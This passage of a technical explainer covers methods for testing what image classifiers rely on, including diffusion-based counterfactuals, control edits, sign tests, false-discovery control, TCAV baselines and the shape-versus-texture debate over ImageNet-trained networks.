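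### Where the realism comes from

Recent methods mostly use diffusion models to make their images realistic. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. To make a new picture, it starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time, often guided by a text description. Because it has learned from a vast number of photographs, the result usually looks like a photograph.

*DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein) uses this property by searching over the inputs of a diffusion model rather than over pixels. It first finds starting noise and text settings that reproduce the original photograph. It then replaces the class in the caption, for example changing "an image of a dog at the beach" to "an image of a cat at the beach". Finally, it adjusts the noise and text settings to raise the classifier's score for "cat" while keeping the picture close to the original. Because the diffusion model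 generates every candidate picture, the search is less likely to raise the score by adding invisible noise.

In a user study, people judged 76.0% of these pictures realistic, compared with 40.4% for an earlier diffusion method from the same group. They preferred the new picture in 59.5% of cases and the old one in 18.1%. These results don't show that people draw correct conclusions about the classifier from the pictures.

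The distance term in DiG-IN also affects which hypotheses its images can suggest. A small boat should need fewer changed pixels than a large one, so DiG-IN outlines the main object and penalises only changes outside it. It will therefore tend to alter the boat and leave the water alone, even if the classifier relies on both. A tester who saw only altered boats might wrongly conclude that the classifier doesn't rely on the water.

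The diffusion model can also mislead in the other direction. If its training images mostly show boats on water, it may add water whenever the caption includes "boat", whether or not the classifier relies on water. Chowdhury and colleagues raise a related objection, that methods with a separate generator may not reflect the boundaries the classifier has learned. Their own method works with the output of the classifier's feature extractor, where a flat boundary separates each pair of classes. The method moves in a straight line from the picture's position to the point that mirrors it across the boundary. A generator trained for this classifier turns points along the line into pictures, so a person can watch the picture change as the classifier's confidence moves from one class to the other.

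To avoid faint adversarial changes, Zeid and Bender train a smoothed copy of the classifier and use it to guide the search. They then measure what share of the images that change the original classifier's answer also change a smoothed classifier's answer. In recognising blond hair, this share was 44.4% when the original classifier guided the search and 86.7% when the smoothed copy did. The comparison probably favours their method, because similarly smoothed classifiers are used both to guide the search and to test the result. It still suggests that more than half of the changed answers in the search guided by the original classifier depended on details that would not affect a slightly different classifier.

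Their method uses existing diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion 3, without training a new one for each dataset. It can produce images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, and the resolution can matter. In one example, changing a face so that the classifier labelled it "blond" also turned the eyes blue, a detail that an older method missed at lower resolution. Their method can also search again while avoiding the regions it changed the first time. If the first result changes the water around a boat, the next may change the sails, which gives the tester a second hypothesis.

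### Turning the result of a search into a test

The post by Machine Learning for Science describes a search in which the target class was "bee". The altered picture gained flowers but no bee, and many of the training pictures of bees also contained flowers. The post concludes that the classifier had learned to predict "bee" from flowers alone. The picture shows only that those flowers were enough in that scene. That flowers generally have this effect is a new hypothesis, which needs to be tested on other photographs of flowers without bees.

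An image found by search often contains several changes, some of which may not affect the prediction. If the hair became lighter and the eyes became blue, the classifier may have responded only to the hair. The tester can restore the brown eyes while keeping the blond hair, and then do the reverse, to see which change mattered in that picture. To find out whether eye colour matters for the class, the tester would have to predict how changing it will affect the score, and then change it in a new set of faces.

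In one experiment, Augustin and colleagues generated pictures for which CLIP, classifying by comparison with class names, was confident about a class and another network was not. CLIP labelled plain waffles "waffle iron" and a spoon on a wooden table "wooden spoon". The researchers then looked for real photographs that fitted descriptions such as "an image of a waffle", and CLIP made the same errors. They show only two photographs for each error, which is enough to confirm that the errors occur in real photographs but not to estimate how often.

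CLIP labelled 14% of ImageNet's validation pictures of viaducts "steel arch bridge". When researchers altered some of these pictures so that CLIP would answer "viaduct", the shape of the arch changed, and they concluded that CLIP distinguished the two classes by this shape. A tester could check this by collecting pictures of steel and stone bridges, with both arch shapes for each material. If the material predicts CLIP's answer and the shape doesn't, their conclusion is wrong.

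Another of their experiments falls between a search and a targeted edit. Earlier researchers had identified units in a network that seemed to respond to the background rather than the animal. Augustin and colleagues altered photographs to raise or lower the activity of one such unit while keeping the animal mostly unchanged. In a photograph of a fiddler crab, lowering the activity removed the sand, and the network's confidence in "fiddler crab" fell from 0.93 to 0.04. In one of a prairie chicken, it removed the dry grass, and confidence fell from 0.87 to 0.01.

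The program wasn't trying to lower the score for the class, but a fall in confidence was likely because the unit is in the last layer before the scores and contributes directly to them. The size of the fall is therefore more informative than its direction. The researchers think it strongly suggests that sand or dry grass alone would trigger the class, but removing a feature can't show that. They tested separately whether a feature alone is enough, by starting from pictures of other classes. Altering the surface of the water, without adding a shark, raised the network's confidence in "great white shark" from 0.02 to 0.29 in a picture of a fireboat and from 0.09 to 0.41 in a picture of an alligator.

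Their images also show that "water" may be too broad a name for a feature. In another network, they found four units that each responded to a different kind of water. Pictures generated to excite one unit produced an average activity between 12.7 and 18.2 in that unit and below 2.7 in the other three. A boat classifier might similarly rely on open sea but not on canals, and a tester who pasted only canals into street scenes would miss that reliance.

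### Changing one property by degrees

A diffusion model can also make a targeted edit if the tester tells it what to change. Penzel and Denzler use models that edit a photograph according to a written instruction, such as one to darken a dog's fur. At each step, the model predicts the noise to remove, once with the instruction and once without it. The program combines the two predictions as

$$\bar e = e_{\text{without}} + s\,(e_{\text{with}} - e_{\text{without}})$$

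where $s$ controls how strongly the edit follows the instruction. By raising $s$ in small steps, the researchers get a series of pictures in which the fur gradually darkens. This works in the opposite direction to the method of Chowdhury and colleagues, which changes the classifier's confidence and shows what happens to the picture.

A series can reveal effects that a comparison of two pictures would miss. Suppose the boat score is 0.9 with a full harbour, 0.7 and then 0.5 as the water level falls, and 0.7 and 0.9 again as the harbour dries out. Comparing only the first and last pictures would suggest that the water had no effect. Penzel and Denzler therefore average the size of the change along the whole series:

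$$E[|\nabla_X|] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} \left|\nabla_x F(I_x)\right|$$

Here $I_x$ is the picture with the property set to level $x$, $F$ is the classifier's score, $\nabla_x F$ is how fast the score changes at that level, and $n$ is the number of levels. Random fluctuations can also produce a high average, so the researchers compare it with the averages they get after shuffling the scores 10,000 times. The average doesn't show whether the score rises or falls, so the tester should also plot the scores.

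One experiment compared three networks that distinguish cats from dogs. One was trained on ordinary pictures, another on dark cats and light dogs, and the third on light cats and dark dogs. As a light-furred dog was gradually darkened, the two biased networks' classifications changed with the fur, while the ordinary network continued to classify it as a dog. Darkening the background didn't change any of the classifications.

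But the average change for this dog was 0.0099 for the ordinary network and 0.0109 and 0.0110 for the biased ones, so this number alone would hardly have distinguished them. The difference became clearer when the researchers lightened the fur in all test pictures of dark cats. The average change was then 0.0015 for the ordinary network, 0.0047 for the network trained on dark cats and 0.0031 for the one trained on dark dogs. The effect of the dog's background was statistically significant in all three networks, even though it was only 0.00006 in one of them, so a statistically significant effect can be too small to matter in use.

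The researchers also applied the idea without a diffusion model. In some collections of skin pictures, coloured patches appear beside harmless moles but not beside melanomas. They trained networks with and without this shortcut, then blended increasingly opaque patches into ten pictures of melanomas. For one type of network, the average change was 0.00531 with the shortcut and 0.00061 without it. As the patches became more visible, the prediction of the network trained with the shortcut changed from melanoma to harmless. Since the researchers knew which networks had learned from biased pictures, this is good evidence that the method can detect a strong shortcut.

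In a further experiment, they tracked networks being trained to tell whether a face was young. They gradually turned the hair grey in a picture of one young person and measured the effect after each round of training. In one type of network, the effect rose and fell sharply even in late rounds, although the network classified the original picture correctly every time. A tester should therefore record which saved version of a classifier they tested, because a little more training may change the result.

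### Choosing how to make the images

The choice of method depends first on whether testing the claim requires adding the feature, removing it or varying its amount. Several methods may then be possible.

| Method | Most useful when | Example for boats | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasting | The feature is compact and has a clear outline | Put a pond into a street scene | The patch hides part of the picture and may look out of place |
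| Removing | Something neutral can fill the gap | Replace the water around a yacht with gravel | The filling may affect the score too |
| Physical staging | The tester has access to the object and the camera | Photograph a ship before and after a dock is drained | It is slow and covers few objects |
| Editing with a generative model | The feature is spread out or comes in degrees | Lower the water in a harbour step by step | Other parts of the picture may change |
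| Full generation | No suitable photograph exists to start from | Make a picture of an ocean liner in a desert | There is no original to compare it with |

Penzel and Denzler favour generative models for general use because they apply to many properties and need less human work. That makes sense for features like fur colour, which would be tedious to change by hand. For features like the horse tag, cutting and pasting is simpler and makes it easier to see exactly what changed. Even with a good generative model, somebody has to check that each edit changed the intended property. Penzel and Denzler checked by eye and report that some edits failed. The person checking shouldn't know the classifier's scores, for the same reason as with natural photographs.

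The images should also fall within the range that the hypothesis covers. An image of a baseball floating beside a whale can show what a network responds to, but it gives little evidence of how often the network will mistake whales for sharks at sea. If the hypothesis concerns ordinary harbour photographs, a believable image of a yacht at low tide is a better test than one of a yacht surrounded by grey paint, even though the paint removes the water more completely.

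With full generation, the tester has no original image to compare with the result. If the classifier misses many generated boats in deserts, the cause may be the missing water or the way the diffusion model draws boats. As with natural photographs, the tester therefore needs images of boats afloat from the same source. The same model can generate these, showing boats of the same types at similar sizes and angles.

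## Measuring the result and comparing it with controls

The tester has to work out whether the classifier's answers changed by more than chance and clumsy editing would explain. In an invented example, a tester takes 100 photographs of boats afloat and makes two edited versions of each. The first replaces the water with grass. The second is a control, which replaces a patch of sky about as large as the water with different sky. The classifier labels 92 of the originals "boat", 55 of the grass versions and 89 of the controls.

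The grass edit lowers the count by 37, but the sky edit also lowers it by 3 without touching the water. The drop beyond the control is therefore

$$(92-55)-(92-89)=34$$

percentage points.

### Counting the answers that changed

These totals combine changes in both directions. With grass, 40 photographs lost the label "boat", and 3 of the 8 that the classifier had originally missed gained it.

| Version | Labelled "boat" | Lost | Gained | Two-sided p-value |
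|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92 | | | |
| Water replaced by grass | 55 | 40 | 3 | 0.000000003 |
| Sky replaced by other sky | 89 | 6 | 3 | 0.51 |

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this lopsided if the edit had no systematic effect. In this table it comes from the exact sign test, which uses only the photographs whose label changed. If the edit had no systematic effect, a change would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a coin toss. For the grass edit, the probability of 3 or fewer gains among 43 changes is

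$$\frac{\binom{43}{0}+\binom{43}{1}+\binom{43}{2}+\binom{43}{3}}{2^{43}}=\frac{13{,}288}{2^{43}}\approx 1.5\times10^{-9}$$

Doubling this, to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction, gives about 3 in a billion. For the sky edit, the same calculation with 3 gains among 9 changes gives 130/512, which doubles to about 0.51. Chance could easily produce that result, although nine changes are too few to show that the sky edit has no effect.

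Neither test compares the two edits with each other. To do that, the tester should count the photographs for which only one edited version gets the label "boat". The totals above give only a range for this number. In the least favourable case, 43 photographs would get the label only with the new sky and 9 only with the grass, and the p-value would still be about 2 in a million. All of these calculations assume that the photographs are independent. Ten pictures of the same yacht, for example, would violate that assumption.

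The sky edit leaves the hull's outline alone, while the grass edit has to follow that outline and may damage it. A tester who uses a generative model could make a closer control by replacing the water with different water. This edit covers the same area and has the same border as the grass edit, so if few images lose their label after it, damage along the hull probably isn't what lowered the count after the grass edit.

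### Effect size and significance

The p-value doesn't measure how much the classifier relies on water. Suppose another tester edits 10,000 photographs, and 300 lose the label while 200 gain it. The p-value is below 1 in 100,000, which is good evidence of an effect, but the count has fallen by only one percentage point. If a tester edits ten photographs, and 4 lose the label while none gains it, the count falls by 40 points. The effect may be large, but the p-value is 0.125, so the evidence for it is weak.

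A tester should therefore report the effect with a margin of error. For the drop of 34 points, an approximate 95% interval runs from 22 to 46 points in the least favourable case.

The strong version of the boat hypothesis predicted that the score would fall by at least 0.2, so testing it requires the scores too. For each photograph, the tester subtracts the grass version's boat score from the control version's, then averages the differences. Suppose the differences average 0.31, with a standard deviation of 0.4. With 100 photographs, the 95% interval runs from about 0.23 to 0.39, entirely above 0.2. With 25 photographs and the same average and standard deviation, it would run from about 0.15 to 0.47, and the tester couldn't say whether the prediction was right.

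### When nothing happens in 60 trials

The tester also wants to know whether water is enough by itself, and collects 60 photographs of water without a boat. The classifier labels none of them "boat". The observed rate is zero, but the true rate could be higher. If the classifier gave the label to a fraction $p$ of such photographs, the chance of seeing none in 60 would be $(1-p)^{60}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

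$$(1-p)^{60}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/60}\approx 0.049$$

The data are therefore compatible with a rate of up to 4.9% among photographs collected in the same way. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick approximation of this upper bound, here 5%. Lowering the bound to 1% would take 299 photographs, none of them classified as "boat".

The two tests suggest that water contributes to the answer "boat" but don't show that water alone is enough. Water also isn't always necessary, since the classifier still labeled 52 of the 92 boats "boat" when they were on grass.

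### Trying many hypotheses

A tester who has looked at heatmaps and sorted outputs may have 20 hypotheses about the boat classifier, not one. If all 20 are false, the tests are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 0.64$$

A tester who reports only the hypothesis that "worked" will then often report a false one. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each p-value has to be below 0.0025, which the grass result would pass easily. The correction has to count every hypothesis the tester tried, including those left out of the report.

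The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false alarm, so it can miss many real effects when there are hundreds of tests. The alternative is to control the false discovery rate, the average share of false findings among those reported. In *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2020) control this rate when testing parts of an image. They replace each part with plausible content and test whether the classifier's original output is surprisingly high compared with its output after the replacement. For photographs, the content comes from an inpainting model, which fills a gap to match its surroundings.

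Their first method makes $K$ different replacements for each part and calculates

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{\text{replacements that score at least as high as the original}\}}{K+1}$$

It then applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the $N$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank $k$ at which the p-value is at most $k\alpha/N$, and reports the first $k$ parts as important. Here $\alpha$ is the false discovery rate the tester will accept.

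Thousands of inpaintings per part would take too long, so Burns and colleagues use a second method for photographs, with one replacement per part. Let $z$ be the fall in the score when a part is replaced. The method looks for the lowest threshold $z^*$ at which

$$\frac{1+\#\{z\le -z^*\}}{\#\{z\ge z^*\}}\le\alpha$$

and reports every part with $z\ge z^*$. If a part doesn't matter, replacing it is as likely to raise the score as to lower it. The number of large rises therefore estimates how many of the large falls are flukes.

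They applied this to the network Inception v3 and 50 ImageNet photographs, in which they had outlined 222 patches by hand. The method selected 72 of the patches at a target rate of 20%. In one photograph of two impalas, it selected only the animal on the right, whereas LIME, the method from the husky study, selected only the one on the left. Replacing the left impala lowered the probability of "impala" only from 0.904 to 0.898, while replacing the right one lowered it to 0.307.

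The 20% limit on false alarms is not guaranteed here, because the proof for the second method assumes independent parts. For several patches in one photograph, it guarantees only that the rate is at most the target multiplied by the number of patches. With 222 patches in 50 photographs, at least one photograph has five or more, so the guaranteed limit is 100%. In simulations with known answers, the rate stayed below 20% in almost every case, and the highest was 21.2%. Controlling false alarms can also make a method miss features that matter. In one simulation with correlated features, the first method found none of them.

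A poor replacement can also produce a misleading finding that no correction removes. In a photograph of an airship, the method selected a patch of empty sky because the inpainted sky looked unrealistic and lowered the probability of "airship" from 0.970 to 0.811. Replacing the airship itself lowered it to 0.052. The calculation treats both drops as effects of the replaced content.

Burns and colleagues also warn that the largest effects found in a search tend to be overestimates, a problem known as the winner's curse. *SpurLens* has this problem because each gap it reports is the largest of 32.

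### Random concepts

Control edits work for tests that change images. Tests of the network's internals need baselines too, because they can return a number for almost anything. For example, *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV, a method for scoring concepts, with a built-in check against meaningless ones.

To test "water" for the class "boat", a tester collects pictures of water and a set of random pictures, runs both through the network, and records the activity in one layer. A simple linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets. The direction at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the water pictures, is the concept vector $v$. For each boat picture $x$, the tester calculates

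$$S(x)=\nabla h\big(f(x)\big)\cdot v$$

where $f(x)$ is the layer's activity and $h$ turns that activity into the boat score. $S(x)$ is positive if a small step in the water direction would raise the score. The TCAV score is the fraction of boat pictures for which it is positive.

A randomly chosen set of pictures also yields a vector, and therefore a score. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with different random pictures, typically 500 times, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. In one layer of the network GoogLeNet, "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed this check. Among the concepts that passed, "striped" was consistently the most important.

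"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" also tests TCAV in a case where the right answer was roughly known. Four networks were trained on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions that were correct to varying degrees, then tested on pictures without captions. A network that had relied on the captions should do badly on this test. TCAV's scores for the image and the caption closely matched the test results. Fifty people who saw saliency maps correctly identified whether the image or the caption was more important only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

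*Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) later reported that the significance check was too lenient. The t-test accepted 100% of the false concepts the paper considered. A permutation test, which shuffles the labels of the concept and random pictures to make meaningless vectors, accepted none. According to the paper, the t-test underestimates how much the scores of meaningless vectors vary. This may be partly because the repeated runs change the random pictures but keep the same concept pictures. An arbitrary set of 30 photographs could repeatedly produce a score of 0.6, and with 500 runs even a small, consistent departure from 0.5 will look significant.

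A better baseline also replaces the concept's pictures with random ones. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) compares a concept's scores with the scores of these random concepts and requires a p-value below 0.01. The average random score is often very close to 0.5, but it is safer to measure it than to assume it.

The score for a borderline concept can remain unstable even when extra pictures make $v$ more precise, because it counts only the signs of $S(x)$. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) point out in *α-TCAV* that if a concept has almost no influence, $S(x)$ lies near zero and tiny changes in $v$ can flip its sign. They propose replacing each yes-or-no count with $\Phi(\alpha S(x))$, a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero, with $\alpha$ setting its steepness. A concept with no clear influence then consistently scores near one half.

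Even a stable, significant TCAV score doesn't establish reliance, as the experiment with coloured bars showed.

### Untrained networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had tested many points without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem. It collects reports of methods that found plausible explanations in networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. One example is the saliency maps that barely changed when researchers randomised a network.

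The paper proposes a test against such networks. The tester runs the whole analysis on the trained network and calculates a number $T_{\text{obs}}$ for how well the explanation fits. The tester then makes $B$ networks of the same design with random weights, repeats the analysis on each, and calculates

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{T_{\text{random}}\ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05, so the trained network has to beat all 20.

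The paper's experiments use language models. One used a linear classifier to separate positive film reviews from negative ones based on the internal activity of BERT, a network trained on text. The classifier did clearly better than guessing at every layer, but no layer's result was statistically distinguishable from that of the same layer in 20 random networks. The test doesn't reject everything, since BERT's middle layers did beat the random networks at recognising parts of speech. The experiment shows that "better than guessing" can be far too easy a standard, though it is unknown how many published findings about image classifiers would pass the stricter test.

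Labels are a poor measure for comparing the boat classifier with untrained networks, because an untrained network is unlikely to label most boats "boat". The tester could instead record the share of pictures in which the grass edit lowers the boat score more than the sky edit does. In an untrained network, this share might be far from one half, for example because the grass changes the picture's brightness more than the new sky does. If the trained classifier's share were no higher than that of the untrained networks, the tester could conclude little from the result about what the classifier learned from boats.

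*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks testers for several other things:

- State which behaviour the explanation covers, on which inputs, what kinds of explanation are allowed and how to measure the fit.
- Report how badly even the best explanation fits, and whether others fit equally well.
- Show how much the result varies with the data, the random starting point and the choices made in the analysis.
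- Compare it with suitable baselines, such as networks with some layers randomised, shuffled labels or partly trained networks.
- Say whether the claim is descriptive, predictive or causal, and which alternatives remain.

Several of these baselines need no retraining and cost little. The paper exempts exploratory work.

It also calls the comparison with random networks a low bar. Doing better than random networks shows that training made a difference, but two incompatible explanations can both do better. Networks often contain several mechanisms that can each produce the same answer alone. If the boat classifier can use either water or an open horizon, removing only one of them may leave the label unchanged. The 52 boats that kept their label on grass could include such cases. Removing both features from those photographs would show whether they do.

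### From single images to a class

Each edited photograph supports a claim only about itself. Hinns and Martens (2024), in *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables*, combine such results into a table for a class or a whole dataset. One program divides each picture into named segments, such as "sea" or "person". Another edits a segment, and the classifier labels the result. The basic count for a segment name $l$ is

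$$CoF(l)=\sum_{x}\sum_{j}\mathbf 1\big(\text{segment } j \text{ of picture } x \text{ has name } l \text{ and editing it changes the label}\big)$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

They tried this on ImageNet's rowing boats with the ResNet-50 classifier. An inpainting model replaced the water with grass, and the prediction changed for 68.8% of the segments named "river" and 71.5% of those named "sea". In one case, the classifier labeled a rowing boat a "tub". These percentages describe the class rather than a single image, and another tester could check them. But the table includes no control edit, and the inpainting model sometimes altered the faces of people in the boat or wrote text on the grass, so some of the changed labels may have nothing to do with water. In the invented example, the same kind of table would show at least 43% for water and at least 9%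 for sky, and the sky figure is needed to interpret the water figure.

A frequency's meaning also depends on its denominator. In another experiment, Hinns and Martens added watermarks to 10% of the training pictures of horses and trained a network to tell horses from zebras. Removing a watermark changed the prediction in 1.2% of all pictures, which put watermarks below trees (5.3%), grass (4.6%) and four other kinds of segment. When they divided by the number of times each kind of segment appeared, watermarks came first at 24.5%. The first figure shows how much of the dataset the shortcut affects, and the second shows how strongly the network responds to a watermark when one is present.

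The watermark doesn't stand out very clearly in the second table, since banners reached 23.8% and rocks 21.7%. The comparison is also uneven, because an inpainting model filled in the watermarks while the other segments were only blurred. A fair ranking would need the same edit for every segment, or a control for each kind of edit.

Small counts can make such tables look more informative than they are. Hinns and Martens also divided the watermark results by corner and noticed a slight lean to the left of the picture. The two left corners accounted for 29.6% and 25.9% of cases, and the two right corners for 22.2% each. These percentages match counts of 8, 7, 6 and 6 out of 27. If those were the counts, the left had 15 cases and the right 12, and a sign test gives a p-value of about 0.7.

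## When the test itself misleads

Suppose the tester replaces the water with dry ground in 100 harbour scenes, and the boat score falls by only 0.05 more than after the control edit, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.09. The hypothesis predicted at least 0.2, so this looks like a refutation. But the prediction also depended on assumptions about the images:

- The edit removed the water and changed nothing else that affects the classifier.
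- The edited pictures still resemble the photographs the classifier learned from, so its answers reflect how it normally works.
- "Water" is the right name for what the edit removed.

If $H$ is the hypothesis, $A_1$ to $A_3$ are the assumptions and $P$ is the prediction, then

$$(H \land A_1 \land A_2 \land A_3)\Rightarrow P \quad\text{and therefore}\quad \neg P\Rightarrow(\neg H\lor\neg A_1\lor\neg A_2\lor\neg A_3)$$

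A failed prediction means that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but it doesn't show which. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem, after the physicist Pierre Duhem, who described it for experiments in physics, and the philosopher W. V. Quine, who extended it to knowledge in general. In the harbour scenes, for example, the edit may have left ripples reflected on the hulls. A faulty assumption can also let a false hypothesis pass. Testers can't avoid making assumptions, but they can check most of them separately.

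### Four common faults

A pasted patch can change the classifier's answer just by hiding what was underneath it. Suppose a photograph scores 12 for "grey whale" and 10 for "great white shark", before the classifier converts the scores to probabilities. A patch that covers part of the whale might lower the whale's score to 9 and leave the shark's at 10. The answer changes to "great white shark", although the patch did not raise the shark's score. The probability of "great white shark" still rises, because the probabilities have to add up to 1. An experimenter can detect this problem by recording the unconverted scores and checking whether the new class's score rose, and can avoid it by moving the patch to a part of the picture where it hides nothing important. The baseball pasted onto the whale needs this check too.

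An edit can also alter lighting or edges. Replacing water with sand brightens the lower half of the picture and may leave a hard line along the hull. A tester can match the brightness, soften the border and compare the result with that of an edit that has only the side effect. If the side effect alone moves the score, the original result is suspect. Burgert and colleagues ran such a check on the edit they used to break up shape, which cuts a picture into a grid of squares and shuffles them. Shuffling creates false edges where the squares meet, so they copied only those edges, two pixels wide, onto the unshuffled picture. With an 8-by-8 grid, a standard network's accuracy was 54% with the edges alone and 7% with the full shuffle. The edges, which also interrupt some real contours, therefore accounted for almost half the lost accuracy. For a newer network, ConvNeXtV2, the figures were 91% and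 35%.

Image generators leave traces, such as surfaces that are too smooth. The classifier may be responding to these traces if its score changes when the generator redraws part of a picture without changing the named feature, as with the unconvincing sky behind the airship. The tester should pass both versions of each picture through the generator, then repeat the test with another generator or with edits made by hand. If the effect appears with only one tool, that tool is probably the cause.

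A test can mislead when the hypothesis names too broad a feature. Suppose that removing open sea lowers the boat score by 0.30 and removing a canal lowers it by 0.02. If half the pictures show each, the average drop is 0.16 and the water hypothesis fails, although the classifier relies heavily on open sea. When the effect differs between kinds of the feature by more than chance would explain, the solution is to test each kind separately on new pictures.

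### A cat with an elephant's skin

All four faults come up in the dispute over whether networks trained on ImageNet recognise objects by texture. Researchers had commonly assumed that such networks combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this against the hypothesis that texture matters more. (CNNs are convolutional neural networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image.)

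The researchers first tried black silhouettes and line drawings, which have little or no texture. The networks did much worse on these than people did. That might mean the networks needed texture, but the researchers pointed out that networks trained on photographs also tend to do badly on pictures that look very different from photographs. Because either explanation could account for the results, they made images with more natural statistics.

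The researchers collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 photographs of textures, covering 16 categories such as boat, cat and elephant. All four networks they planned to test had classified every photograph correctly. They then used a style-transfer program, which repaints one picture with the local patterns of another, to combine the photographs into 1,280 images, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions favoured neither shape nor texture and said there was no right or wrong answer.

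For the cat with elephant skin, "cat" counted as a shape answer and "elephant" as a texture answer. The researchers left out all other answers when they calculated

$$\text{shape share}=\frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}}+n_{\text{texture}}}$$

where the two $n$'s are the numbers of shape and texture answers. The share was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

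Geirhos and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet with each picture redrawn in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the class. Its shape share rose to 81%, so the bias toward texture came at least partly from the training pictures. They made the training and test images with different style-transfer programs, which makes it less likely that the network had adapted to traces left by one program. They also ran a test without style transfer, using texture photographs cut to the outlines of objects. The networks still classified more of these images by texture than by shape, but by a smaller margin. The researchers consider these results much harder to interpret.

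### What the combined images contained

The experiment shows how the networks classified these images. The conclusion that they rely on texture depends on what the images contained, and several later papers dispute that.

The name "texture" can mislead, because Geirhos and colleagues used it for any region with much the same statistics throughout. Their texture images for bottles were photographs of many bottles side by side. A network that answered "bottle" could have responded to the outline of one small bottle, which most people would call a shape. Burgert and colleagues object that the texture images also carried colour and parts of outlines into the combined images.

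They also point out that style transfer applied the texture to the background as well as the object. If a network adds up evidence from all parts of an image, this gives texture an advantage it doesn't have in ordinary photographs. They suspect that the icons in the human experiment encouraged people to match shapes. Geirhos and colleagues had found that people often chose the shape even when told to go by texture, but those people were clicking on the same icons.

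In many of the images, one cue hides the other. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, give the example of a keyboard that is unrecognisable under an elephant's texture. They asked 88 people to name the shape or the texture in images from the original set. Agreement was 0.73 for shape and only 0.29 for texture, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The pasted patch has the same flaw, except that here either cue can be hidden.

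The result also depends on the counting method. When Kim and colleagues counted answers from all of the convolutional networks' classes, the answers matched the shape for an average of 4% of the images and the texture for 21%. With a restricted list of classes, the figures were 20% and 30%. Calculated from these averages, shape's share of the matching answers is 16% in the first case and 40% in the second, so texture leads both times but by very different margins. This share also doesn't show how often a network's answers match either one. It is 80% for a network that matches 8% of shapes and 2% of textures, and also for one that matches 80% and 20%.

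Kim and colleagues made new images that isolate one cue at a time, and scored networks by how high they ranked the right class. ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.49 on these images, where 0.5 means no preference, compared with 0.77 on the original images. However, they chose classes that people and networks could easily recognise from one of the two cues, and balanced the cues. These choices may partly explain why the result was close to 0.5.

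### Removing one feature at a time

Burgert and colleagues avoided the forced choice between shape and texture by weakening one feature at a time in 800 ordinary photographs from 16 categories. Shuffling a 3-by-3 grid disrupted global shape, and a 6-by-6 grid local shape. A filter smoothed fine detail while mostly keeping strong edges, and converting to greyscale removed colour. Twenty people did the same task, choosing from written class names instead of icons or pressing a "not clear" button. The table shows the percentage of the original accuracy that remained.

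| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
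| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Disrupting local shape did the most damage in every row. The two ResNet-50s have the same design, so the rise from 27.6% to 61.8% must come from training. But modern training isn't always enough, as EfficientNet's 24.0% shows. CLIP came closest to people. In a separate analysis, the standard network relied more on local shape than on texture for 88% of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The exceptions included corn, zebras and stone walls, which have distinctive repeated patterns.

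The order changed in other fields. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s from scratch on five collections of medical images and five of satellite and aerial images. Removing colour badly hurt most of the medical networks, but not the one for chest X-rays, which are already grey. The satellite networks depended more on texture than the others, perhaps because fields and residential areas look like repeated patterns from above. When the researchers started from a network already trained on ImageNet, smoothing texture or removing colour did up to 20% less damage to the satellite networks. A claim that convolutional networks in general rely on a particular feature is therefore too broad.

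The comparison between shape and texture also has a weakness, because the image changes probably removed more of the shape than of the texture. By the researchers' measures, the 6-by-6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape, while a smoothing filter nearly identical to the one used in the comparison left 52% of the texture.

This imbalance is why Jiang and colleagues compared edits that do similar damage instead, and found more reliance on texture. They also object to the shape measure itself. Moving a picture five pixels sideways lowers it sharply, although anyone can still see what the picture shows. Their alternative describes each picture by a fixed set of image statistics and calculates

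$$\text{SDI}=1-\frac{J_{\text{edited}}}{J_{\text{original}}}$$

where $J$ is the spread between classes divided by the spread within them. An SDI of 0 means that the statistics separate the classes as well as before.

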